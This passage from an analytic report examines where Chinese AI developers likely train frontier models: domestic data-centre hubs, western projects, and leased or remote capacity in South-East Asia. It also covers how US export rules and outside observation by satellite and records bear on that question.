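| Meituan | Beijing | Cluster of over 50,000 chips, no place in Cunningham's account | Unknown | Training LongCat 2.0 | Fairly good for the run, though below the frontier |
| Moonshot | Beijing | Guizhou | Interior hub | Training Kimi, according to official media | Weak; no site or version |
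| Moonshot | Beijing | Ulanqab, on Alibaba's systems | Interior hub | Inference | Very weak |
| Huawei | Shenzhen | Horinger and Guizhou | Interior hubs | Training and inference | Weak to moderate; owns the sites, but no run tied to one |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Ulanqab | Interior hub | Training and inference | Moderate; a company claim that names no model |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Ulanqab, possibly VNET's campus | Interior hub | Training-related requests, according to VNET | Weak; tenant uncertain |
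| Tencent | Shenzhen | Shanghai, Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou | Eastern hubs | Clusters for rent in 2024 | Weak |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Recruiting for its own data centres | Unclear | Unclear | Too little to judge |

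## Training outside the hubs and outside China

Most of the sites that reporters have linked to individual developers are in hubs. But investors have also planned very large AI data centres in Chinese provinces outside the hubs, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained recent models in South-East Asia.

### The Xinjiang and Qinghai projects

Xinjiang and Qinghai are sunny, windy and thinly populated western regions, and neither is a hub. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments there approved 39 data centres whose investors planned to install more than 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. American rules barred the sale of both chips to China. Bloomberg uncovered the plans in July 2025 from investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, an account of the investigation, puts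 about 70% of the planned capacity, or 80,500 chips, in one state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The other projects were much smaller. For example, Nyocor, an energy company, planned to install about 5,000 H100s in phases, starting with 2,000.

With all its chips, the Yiwu site could train frontier models. It would have about as much computing capacity as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's campus in Horinger, and could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in three or four days if all the chips worked together efficiently.

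Bloomberg confirmed a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Tom's Hardware adds that a large solar power tower stood nearby to provide steady electricity. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. Many of the others may have existed only on paper.

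The filings didn't explain how the investors would get the chips. People familiar with American smuggling investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no network able to bring 100,000 restricted chips to one place. Two former Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 in all of China. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had 115,000, or that smaller numbers had gone to central sites, according to extracts from its article posted by skybrian.

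The officials' estimate now looks far too low. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers had brought in about 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and even the low end of its range is 193,500. China could therefore have had enough restricted chips for the Xinjiang and Qinghai plans, though the chips may have gone elsewhere. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a data centre in Shanghai, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Shanghai is inside an eastern hub and much closer to the developers' offices than Xinjiang or Qinghai.

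The evidence about tenants is also thin. An employee of one of the largest investment firms in the Yiwu area told Bloomberg that DeepSeek and other start-ups had expressed interest, but that is far from signing a lease, and an investor has an obvious reason to mention a famous name. The following year, DeepSeek was recruiting data-centre managers in Ulanqab. The investment firm planned to spend about 5 billion yuan in 2025 and 2026. At ChinaTalk's price for H200 servers, or about $61,000 per chip, that would buy roughly 11,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings.

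Xinjiang already had some AI capacity. Tom's Hardware cites official statements that one completed data centre there had 24,000 petaflops, equal to about 12,000 H100s, and that cities such as Chongqing could use it. This fits Chongqing's later plan to count a computing base in Xinjiang towards the capacity it can dispatch. A company that rents computing from an official hub could therefore have its work done outside the hubs.

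The approvals are better evidence about local government than about training. They came nearly three years after the state launched its programme, so the choice of official hubs did not stop local officials from backing large AI projects elsewhere. Officials in Xinjiang offered a 20% discount on electricity. But if a data centre in Yiwu is empty, no developer has trained anything there, so it is not evidence that developers ignore the hubs or that they go wherever power is cheapest.

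### Datong and the edge of the Beijing region

ByteDance's campus in Datong, Shanxi province, is a much firmer example of a major developer building outside the hubs. Data Center Dynamics' *ByteDance to develop $614m AI data center in Shanxi province, China* reports that a company controlled by ByteDance received approval for a second phase in Guangling County, with 12,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each. That is about 151 megawatts of IT power, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei. The data-centre directory Baxtel lists one building on the campus as operating since 2025 and another as planned for 2027.

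The planned investment is 4.5 billion yuan, or $614 million. At ChinaTalk's prices, buildings of this size would cost about $900 million without any chips, so the budget can't include many chips. A 12-kilowatt cabinet has enough power for about one eight-chip H100 server but far too little for Nvidia's newest racks, so the design would suit older AI chips or ordinary servers.

ByteDance reportedly expanded to meet demand from users. Wency Chen, in *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China*, linked the investment to the company's popular AI services, including the chatbot Doubao. This suggests the centre is meant for inference, though ByteDance could use spare chips there for training.

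Geographically, the campus is almost part of the Beijing region. Guangling is less than 200 km from central Beijing and borders Zhangjiakou. Companies were treating Datong as part of the region before the state designated the hubs. In October 2020, Chindata, ByteDance's main data-centre supplier, opened a 50-megawatt building there on a campus that already had "Pan-Beijing Area" in its name (Zheng, 2020, *Asia's largest single data center opens in Shanxi*).

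Datong has a large computing industry despite not having hub status. Its mayor told China Daily that the industry used 4.3 billion kWh of electricity in 2024 and would probably use more than 6 billion in 2025. Ulanqab, the busiest city in the interior hubs, used 4.3 billion in 2025, so Datong was well ahead of it, at least until Ulanqab's rapid growth in 2026.

Most of that electricity, however, went to ordinary cloud computing rather than AI, at least in 2025. The mayor put Datong's capacity at nearly 25,000 petaflops and its server count at 736,000. Six billion kWh a year is an average of 685 megawatts, or a little under one kilowatt per server including cooling. An eight-chip AI server needs more than ten times as much. If the 25,000 petaflops are at 16-bit precision, AI chips could supply all of them with 44 to 78 megawatts, about a tenth of the total.

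Baxtel also cites an October 2026 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ByteDance accounts for about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, which exceeds 24 gigawatts. ByteDance would then have nearly 5 gigawatts, of which the second phase in Datong would be about 3%, leaving the company plenty of other places to train.

ByteDance's decision to build in Datong suggests that being near Beijing matters more to it than being in a hub. But Datong's cheap land and power could also explain the decision, and ByteDance added a second phase there partly because it had already built the first. No one has shown that ByteDance trained a frontier model in the city. Still, counting only the official hubs would miss one of northern China's largest concentrations of servers.

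### Alibaba and ByteDance in South-East Asia

The strongest evidence of training outside the hubs concerns data centres abroad. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* reprints a Financial Times report from November 2025, in which two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese companies typically leased data centre space from non-Chinese owners, which American rules allowed. Many data centres in Singapore and Malaysia had the advanced Nvidia chips that the United States kept out of China.

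The sources described a steady increase in overseas training after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20. Neither electricity prices in Inner Mongolia nor the Chinese programme had suddenly changed. This timing is what one would expect if access to chips decides where developers train.

According to the report, DeepSeek was the exception and trained in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect. This also fits the chip explanation, since a developer with enough good chips at home had little reason to rent them in Malaysia. The report doesn't name a city, so it is unclear whether the training took place in an interior hub.

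The Financial Times account is second-hand, and the companies didn't comment. It names the Qwen and Doubao families but no particular version, and doesn't specify how much of the work happened abroad. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim by Alibaba Cloud's Wang Zhaoyang that training is moving to western China, though it is quite possible that Alibaba does both. It could pre-train its largest models on Nvidia chips abroad and use Ulanqab for smaller models, later stages of training and customers' jobs.

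Chinese data rules encourage companies to pre-train models abroad and adapt them in China. Companies can't send private data out of the country, so they have to adapt a model to a Chinese client's records in China. Pre-training relies much more on public text, which is easier to move. A data centre in Guizhou or Inner Mongolia could therefore be used for a lot of training on models that were pre-trained in Malaysia.

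### Moonshot in Thailand

Moonshot is another developer linked to overseas computing. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with these Blackwell chips. Moonshot did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

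Kratsios was surer that Moonshot had used the chips than that it had trained on them, which he said was only "likely". Some support for the training claim comes from The Information, which reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). A few thousand GB300s would be enough to pre-train K3, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed an enormous site. This is better evidence about K3 than the official claim that Guizhou supplied computing for training Kimi, because that claim doesn't name a version.

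Examining the finished models is unlikely to show where they were trained. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces can identify the type of chip, but a Blackwell in Thailand is the same as one in Shanghai or Inner Mongolia.

### How much of the computing is abroad

ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI computing power that Chinese companies can use, including chips they access remotely in other countries. The table regroups ChinaTalk's central estimates by how useful the chips are for training.

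| Chips available to Chinese companies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Nvidia H20s and AMD's equivalent, in China | 245,000 |
| Nvidia A100s, A800s and H800s bought legally, in China | 217,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, in China | 452,000 |
| Chips reached remotely abroad | 1,026,000 |

Chips abroad make up about 36% of the total. Their share of the hardware best suited to training is probably higher, because Chinese developers prefer to pre-train on powerful Nvidia chips. About 60% of the chips are abroad if Chinese chips and the H20 group are excluded. The uncertainty is very large. ChinaTalk's range for remote access alone is 600,000 to 1.8 million, and combining it with the range for smuggled chips gives a share from under 30% to over 80%.

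ChinaTalk estimated its overseas figure with a simulation that assigned ranges to known projects and applied a multiplier for undiscovered computing capacity. Among the known projects, a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest single source of uncertainty. Many of the chips counted are also used to serve users outside China, so 60% is a rough share of the suitable hardware, not of the training itself.

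Distance from China hardly matters to a training run that stays inside a Malaysian data centre, just as distance hardly matters to a run in Ulanqab. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Johor, so a round trip takes around 54 milliseconds with the usual allowance for indirect cables. That delay would be a serious problem for a run split between the two countries. ChinaTalk cites latency as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use the overseas chips for large training runs, but a reader disagrees in a comment below the article, and this calculation supports the reader.

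A better reason for doubt is that the total includes capacity rented from many companies across Asia, Europe and the United States. A thousand chips in each of ten countries can't do the work of a single cluster of ten thousand, so the large sites in South-East Asia matter most for frontier training.

### What the American rules changed in 2026

The United States changed its chip rules several times during 2026, initially in a way that could have brought training back to China. From 15 January it began to consider licences for selling H200-class chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap a product's shipments to China at half of those to American customers. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because they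 were unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulators.

In May the Commerce Department confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are located, need a licence to receive advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The licence requirement made it harder for Chinese companies to own new overseas clusters, but they could still rent from others.

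A rule that took effect on 19 November covers renting too. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. Cornelißen puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

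Pre-training V4-Pro on 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take just over a year. The rule therefore allows experiments without a licence but effectively requires one for frontier training. Linked data centres count as a single data centre, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

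Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance could therefore keep large numbers of chips in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok users even if it had to stop training language models there. A ByteDance data centre abroad will be weaker evidence that the company trains models there than it was in 2025.

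Chinese companies' reactions suggest how much they depended on foreign sites. Before the rule came out, they were trying to reserve more Nvidia capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If computing limits how fast it works, at least half of the computing Moonshot uses to develop models is abroad. This estimate is rough, and a company facing a new restriction has some reason to stress the damage.

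Z.ai's delay is more surprising because it reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but now aims for the end of the year, and the release could slip into 2027, according to Cornelißen. Z.ai may have been using Nvidia chips abroad for its newer model. American developers have also been making it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers, which could explain part of the delay.

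The largest companies are shifting part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, calls renting chips overseas a "crucial workaround" for training advanced models. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of what it budgets for buying and renting Nvidia chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, but none of the three has settled on an amount because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

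If these companies lose their overseas chips, they will have to do more of their training in China on hardware that uses more electricity, which strengthens the case for places like Ulanqab. A move inland in 2027 would then result at least as much from an American export rule as from the Chinese programme. The capacity added inland may also be smaller than the capacity lost overseas, since Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

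## How much the official map tells an outside analyst

The official map is weak evidence of where China trains its frontier AI models. In July 2026 Irene and Nick called East Data, West Computing "fake" in the newsletter ChinaTalk, because most data-centre capacity is on the outskirts of rich eastern cities. In September BloombergNEF found that the north and north-west lead the country in new data-centre projects. These conclusions seem opposite, but much of the disagreement comes from counting different things, and neither group counted frontier training.

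### The "fake" argument and the inland boom

Irene and Nick think China's data centres, much like other countries', spread to the cheaper outskirts of big cities, where technicians and suppliers are still close. Beijing's spread into Hebei, and Shanghai's into nearby parts of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. Their main evidence is CAICT's ranking of provinces, which has only two interior hubs in its top ten. They also point out that only four of the eight hubs are remote, so the programme was never going to transform where the country does its computing.

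The word "fake" is harder to justify for a data centre in Zhangjiakou, which is on the edge of the Beijing region but also in an area the 2021 plan designated for data centres. A reader replying on ChinaTalk objected that "the west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed regions, wherever they are. By that definition, building in a former coal and steel area like Zhangjiakou is a success for the programme. The objection is weaker for Langfang, which is outside the official cluster.

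BloombergNEF's analysts expect data centres' electricity consumption to rise 151% to 329 billion kWh by 2030, according to The Star. They think cheap power, cool weather and available land will draw much of the new construction inland.

Ma (2026) goes further in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, describing the largest clusters as already concentrated in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. This conflicts with Irene and Nick's list, which leaves out Ningxia, although a province can have a very large cluster without having much of the national total. At the standard 2.5 kilowatts each, Zhongwei's 230,000 racks would total about 575 megawatts. That is a lot for one city, but Hebei has more than ten times as many racks in use.

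### What each side counts

| Source | What it counts | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Irene and Nick | Provincial scores for existing computing, 2025 | Mostly the edges of eastern cities |
| The Star, on BloombergNEF | All data-centre projects in the pipeline, September 2026 | More than half in the north and north-west |
| Ma | The largest clusters, from public sources, July 2026 | Inner Mongolia and Ningxia |

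The biggest difference is between existing data centres and new ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of existing capacity in China, about 20 gigawatts of projects with delivery dates and another 30 that companies have only announced. BloombergNEF's forecast implies that the north and north-west has roughly 13% of current capacity, or about 3 gigawatts. If half of the dated projects go there, its share rises to 30%. If half of the announced ones also go there, it reaches 38%. Irene and Nick could therefore still be right about where most data centres are, even if developers build every project in the pipeline.

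The result doesn't depend much on the national total, for which published estimates differ 15-fold, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives a total of 32 gigawatts for the end of 2025. If we start from that figure, the projects that have dates would raise the region's share to 27%.

Both sides also mix AI sites with ordinary data centres. Rystad expects AI and high-performance computing to make up 48% of China's capacity by 2030, according to Industry Asia Pacific's *Rystad Energy Forecasts Massive Growth for China Data Center Capacity*. If the north and north-west have a third of all capacity by then, their share of AI capacity could in theory be anything from zero to 69%.

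The figures for AI capacity alone support part of each argument. Inner Mongolia had about 17% of China's AI capacity in May 2026, according to Trivium China (2026), but has less than 2% of its people. That is hard to reconcile with Irene and Nick's idea that western data centres mainly serve the local population. But Hebei had 21% at the end of 2025, so their point about the edges of eastern cities holds for AI too. The inland boom is also very uneven, and recent growth has been much faster in Inner Mongolia than in Guizhou.

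Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports that some major cities are losing new data centres to towns and counties. This could support either side, since a county may be just outside Shanghai or in Inner Mongolia.

The main disagreement is over whether inland data centres will find users. Irene and Nick expect many to end up as "ghost buildings" that leave poor provinces in debt. Everlyn and colleagues call it lazy to assume that China's data centres are empty. They accept that vacancy is high, but attribute it to the industry's history of building for small customers, which left it with too much of the wrong space and too little for AI. So far, Ulanqab's electricity use suggests that its racks are busy, while Horinger's is too low for the capacity officials claim. If the north and north-west becomes the largest source of capacity by 2028, as BloombergNEF expects, its electricity use will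 be a better guide than its number of buildings to whether the data centres have found users.

They also disagree about why companies build data centres where they do, and their explanations are getting harder to test. China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030, released in late June, treats computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar power, according to Ma. It promotes direct connections between data centres and green power plants, which the previous plan did not mention. If planners now want data centres wherever there is spare electricity, state direction and cheap power will favour the same places. Those places include Qinghai and Xinjiang, which aren't hubs, so the list of hubs may become a less reliable guide to where the state wants data centres.

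### Hub status as a clue

An analyst looking for frontier training sites could treat a data centre's location in a hub as a clue. The likelihood ratio measures how good this clue is. It is the share of training sites that are in hubs, divided by the share of other large data centres that are in hubs. Multiplying the initial odds that a data centre is a training site by this ratio gives the odds once its hub location is known, so a ratio of one means that the clue is useless.

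Suppose that 5 of every 100 large data centres do frontier training, and that 90% of those training sites are in hubs, compared with 80% of the other data centres. The hubs would then contain an average of 4.5 training sites and 76 other data centres, so learning that a data centre is in a hub would raise the chance that it does frontier training from 5% to 5.6%.

The table compares this with other clues. All percentages are illustrative. "Training-class chips" are those developers prefer for pre-training, such as Nvidia's H100 or Blackwell.

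| What the analyst learns | Training sites with this feature | Other large data centres with it | Odds multiplied by | A 5% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in a hub | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| It is outside every hub | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| It has training-class chips | 90% | 15% | 6 | 24% |
| It has training-class chips and a frontier developer as tenant | 80% | 2% | 40 | 68% |

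The 80% figure for other data centres is close to a real one. According to TMTPost's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (2026), the hubs held more than 80% of China's intelligent computing by September 2026, although that is a share of computing capacity rather than of sites. With a figure this high, being in a hub can only be weak evidence that a data centre is a training site. Even if every training site in China were in a hub, the ratio would be only 1.25, and the 5% chance would rise to 6.2%.

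Being in one of the four interior hubs is less common, so it could be a better clue. Inner Mongolia and Guizhou had about 24% of national AI capacity at the end of 2025. If the interior hubs have a quarter of other AI sites and 60% of frontier training sites, a training site is 2.4 times as likely as another AI site to be in one of them. If they have only 10% of training sites, the ratio is 0.4, and finding a data centre in Inner Mongolia should make an analyst less inclined to think it trains frontier models. The evidence doesn't establish which share is closer to the truth, so an analyst would already need to know where frontier models are trained to use the interior hubs as a clue.

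Clues about chips and tenants don't have this problem, but they are hard to confirm. In Epoch AI's directory, ByteDance's link to VNET's campus in Ulanqab is speculative, and the H20 listing for Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei is an estimate. Neither campus belongs in the last row of the table. Even a site that belonged there would have about a one in three chance of not being a training site, because a frontier developer also needs good chips to run its models for users.

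An analyst also can't simply multiply the ratios when the clues overlap. If the analyst already knows that a site has training-class chips, learning that it is in a hub may add nothing, because most sites with such chips could be in hubs whatever the sites are used for. Several newspaper reports that repeat one Bloomberg story also count as only one clue.

### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to assume that all computing capacity is used for training. Xinhua reported that Inner Mongolia's 363,000 petaflops serve both model training and real-time inference, but didn't say how much goes to each. A provincial total also combines machines that could never work on the same job. Trivium China compared Inner Mongolia's capacity in May to Colossus 1, a single AI campus in Memphis. The two may be similar in size, but Inner Mongolia's chips are spread over many data centres in at least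 two cities, with different owners. Power capacity is also an unreliable guide to training. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) thought that only a small fraction of the data centres big enough for a major training run had a sizeable AI cluster. They warned that their findings might not apply to China, and AI has grown enormously since then, but a large data centre still isn't necessarily used for AI.

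An analyst can easily mistake plans for working capacity, especially in Inner Mongolia. According to Trivium China, projects already operating there account for 7.46% of planned investment, so completing every planned project would mean a roughly 13-fold expansion. Nationally, the dated and announced projects would triple the existing 24 gigawatts. Satellite images can also make a site look closer to opening than it is. In May 2026, one building on VNET's campus had all its chillers and lacked only a roof, which suggested that it would open by the end of the year. Epoch AI now expects that whole section of the campus to be fully running only in late 2027 or early 2028.

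An analyst also can't assume that the owner of a data centre or its chips is the user. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists Huawei as the chip owner at Horinger, but Huawei also sells cloud computing, so the jobs on those chips could belong to its customers. The problem is more serious for ByteDance, which rents nearly all of its one-fifth share of China's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A map of ByteDance's own buildings would therefore miss most of its computing. Checking well-known landlords would still leave large gaps, because VNET and GDS, the two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and 2026.

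Ownership is often unclear outside China too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States but could not identify an operator for 53% of them. It names China as a country where the public record has particular gaps.

Ulanqab combines cheap electricity with a short train ride to Beijing, and no interior hub outside Inner Mongolia has both. Many accounts nevertheless use it to stand for the whole west. It is the city journalists visit, and Xinhua calls it a "poster child" for Inner Mongolia's rise. If DeepSeek builds in Ulanqab, that is little reason to expect Moonshot to train in Qingyang.

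### Concentration and visibility in strategic arguments

Some arguments about AI and international security depend on how concentrated a rival's training capacity is and how easily outsiders can see it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls data centres costly to conceal and stresses how much value a single frontier site can contain. The paper covers American facilities abroad, but readers could easily apply its reasoning to China. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the monitoring of training "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power sources are visible.

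Visibility matters even more for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory of deterrence that Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In their account, states hold back from racing for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to disrupt the attempt, which rivals can do only if they notice it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that detection is a bigger problem than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the theory's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats the common assumption that great powers can see the scale and speed of each other's AI efforts as one point where comparisons with nuclear weapons fail.

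China's AI capacity is moderately concentrated by region. Hebei and Inner Mongolia together had a little over a third of it at the end of 2025, so northern China around Beijing matters more than any other part of the country. But training may still be spread across many sites and regions, because an average-sized Chinese data centre has enough power for a recent frontier training run, if a developer can get the chips. Ten thousand H100s, drawing about 18 megawatts, could pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro in four weeks, and the 1,000 or so Chinese facilities that Everlyn and colleagues track average about 24 megawatts.

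Outside analysts have better evidence about China's AI computing capacity than about training. Their estimates of total capacity come within about 20% of the official one, and large new campuses are clearly visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is trying to hide it. That is about the size of the V4-Pro example, but the threshold relies on a single study. Facilities below that size quickly become harder to detect.

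Locating a data centre also doesn't reveal what is in it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, let alone training from inference. Electricity records are inconclusive because factories and cryptocurrency mines can also draw steady power. Sales records identify some owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten count 1.12 million AI chips that researchers have traced to China without linking them to a company. By number alone, that is enough for more than a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

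Public evidence is enough for arguments that need only a rough idea of how much AI capacity China has and which regions are growing, but not for arguments that depend on outsiders knowing where a particular frontier model is being trained. Governments have intelligence that isn't public and may know much more, but an author who assumes this should say so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that satellite images and open sources would be most useful when combined with inspections, which require China's agreement.

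Negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear tests in 1963. They couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismometers, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. According to War on the Rocks, the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

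The assumption of concentration may become more accurate in a few years. If developers move to gigawatt training runs, far fewer sites will be large enough, and most of those in China will probably be in regions with plenty of power. Training overseas could offset this. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese technology giants to double the foreign data-centre capacity they lease between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, not counting the chips they rent from Western clouds. They published that forecast two months before the American rule on remote access took effect, so it may prove too high.
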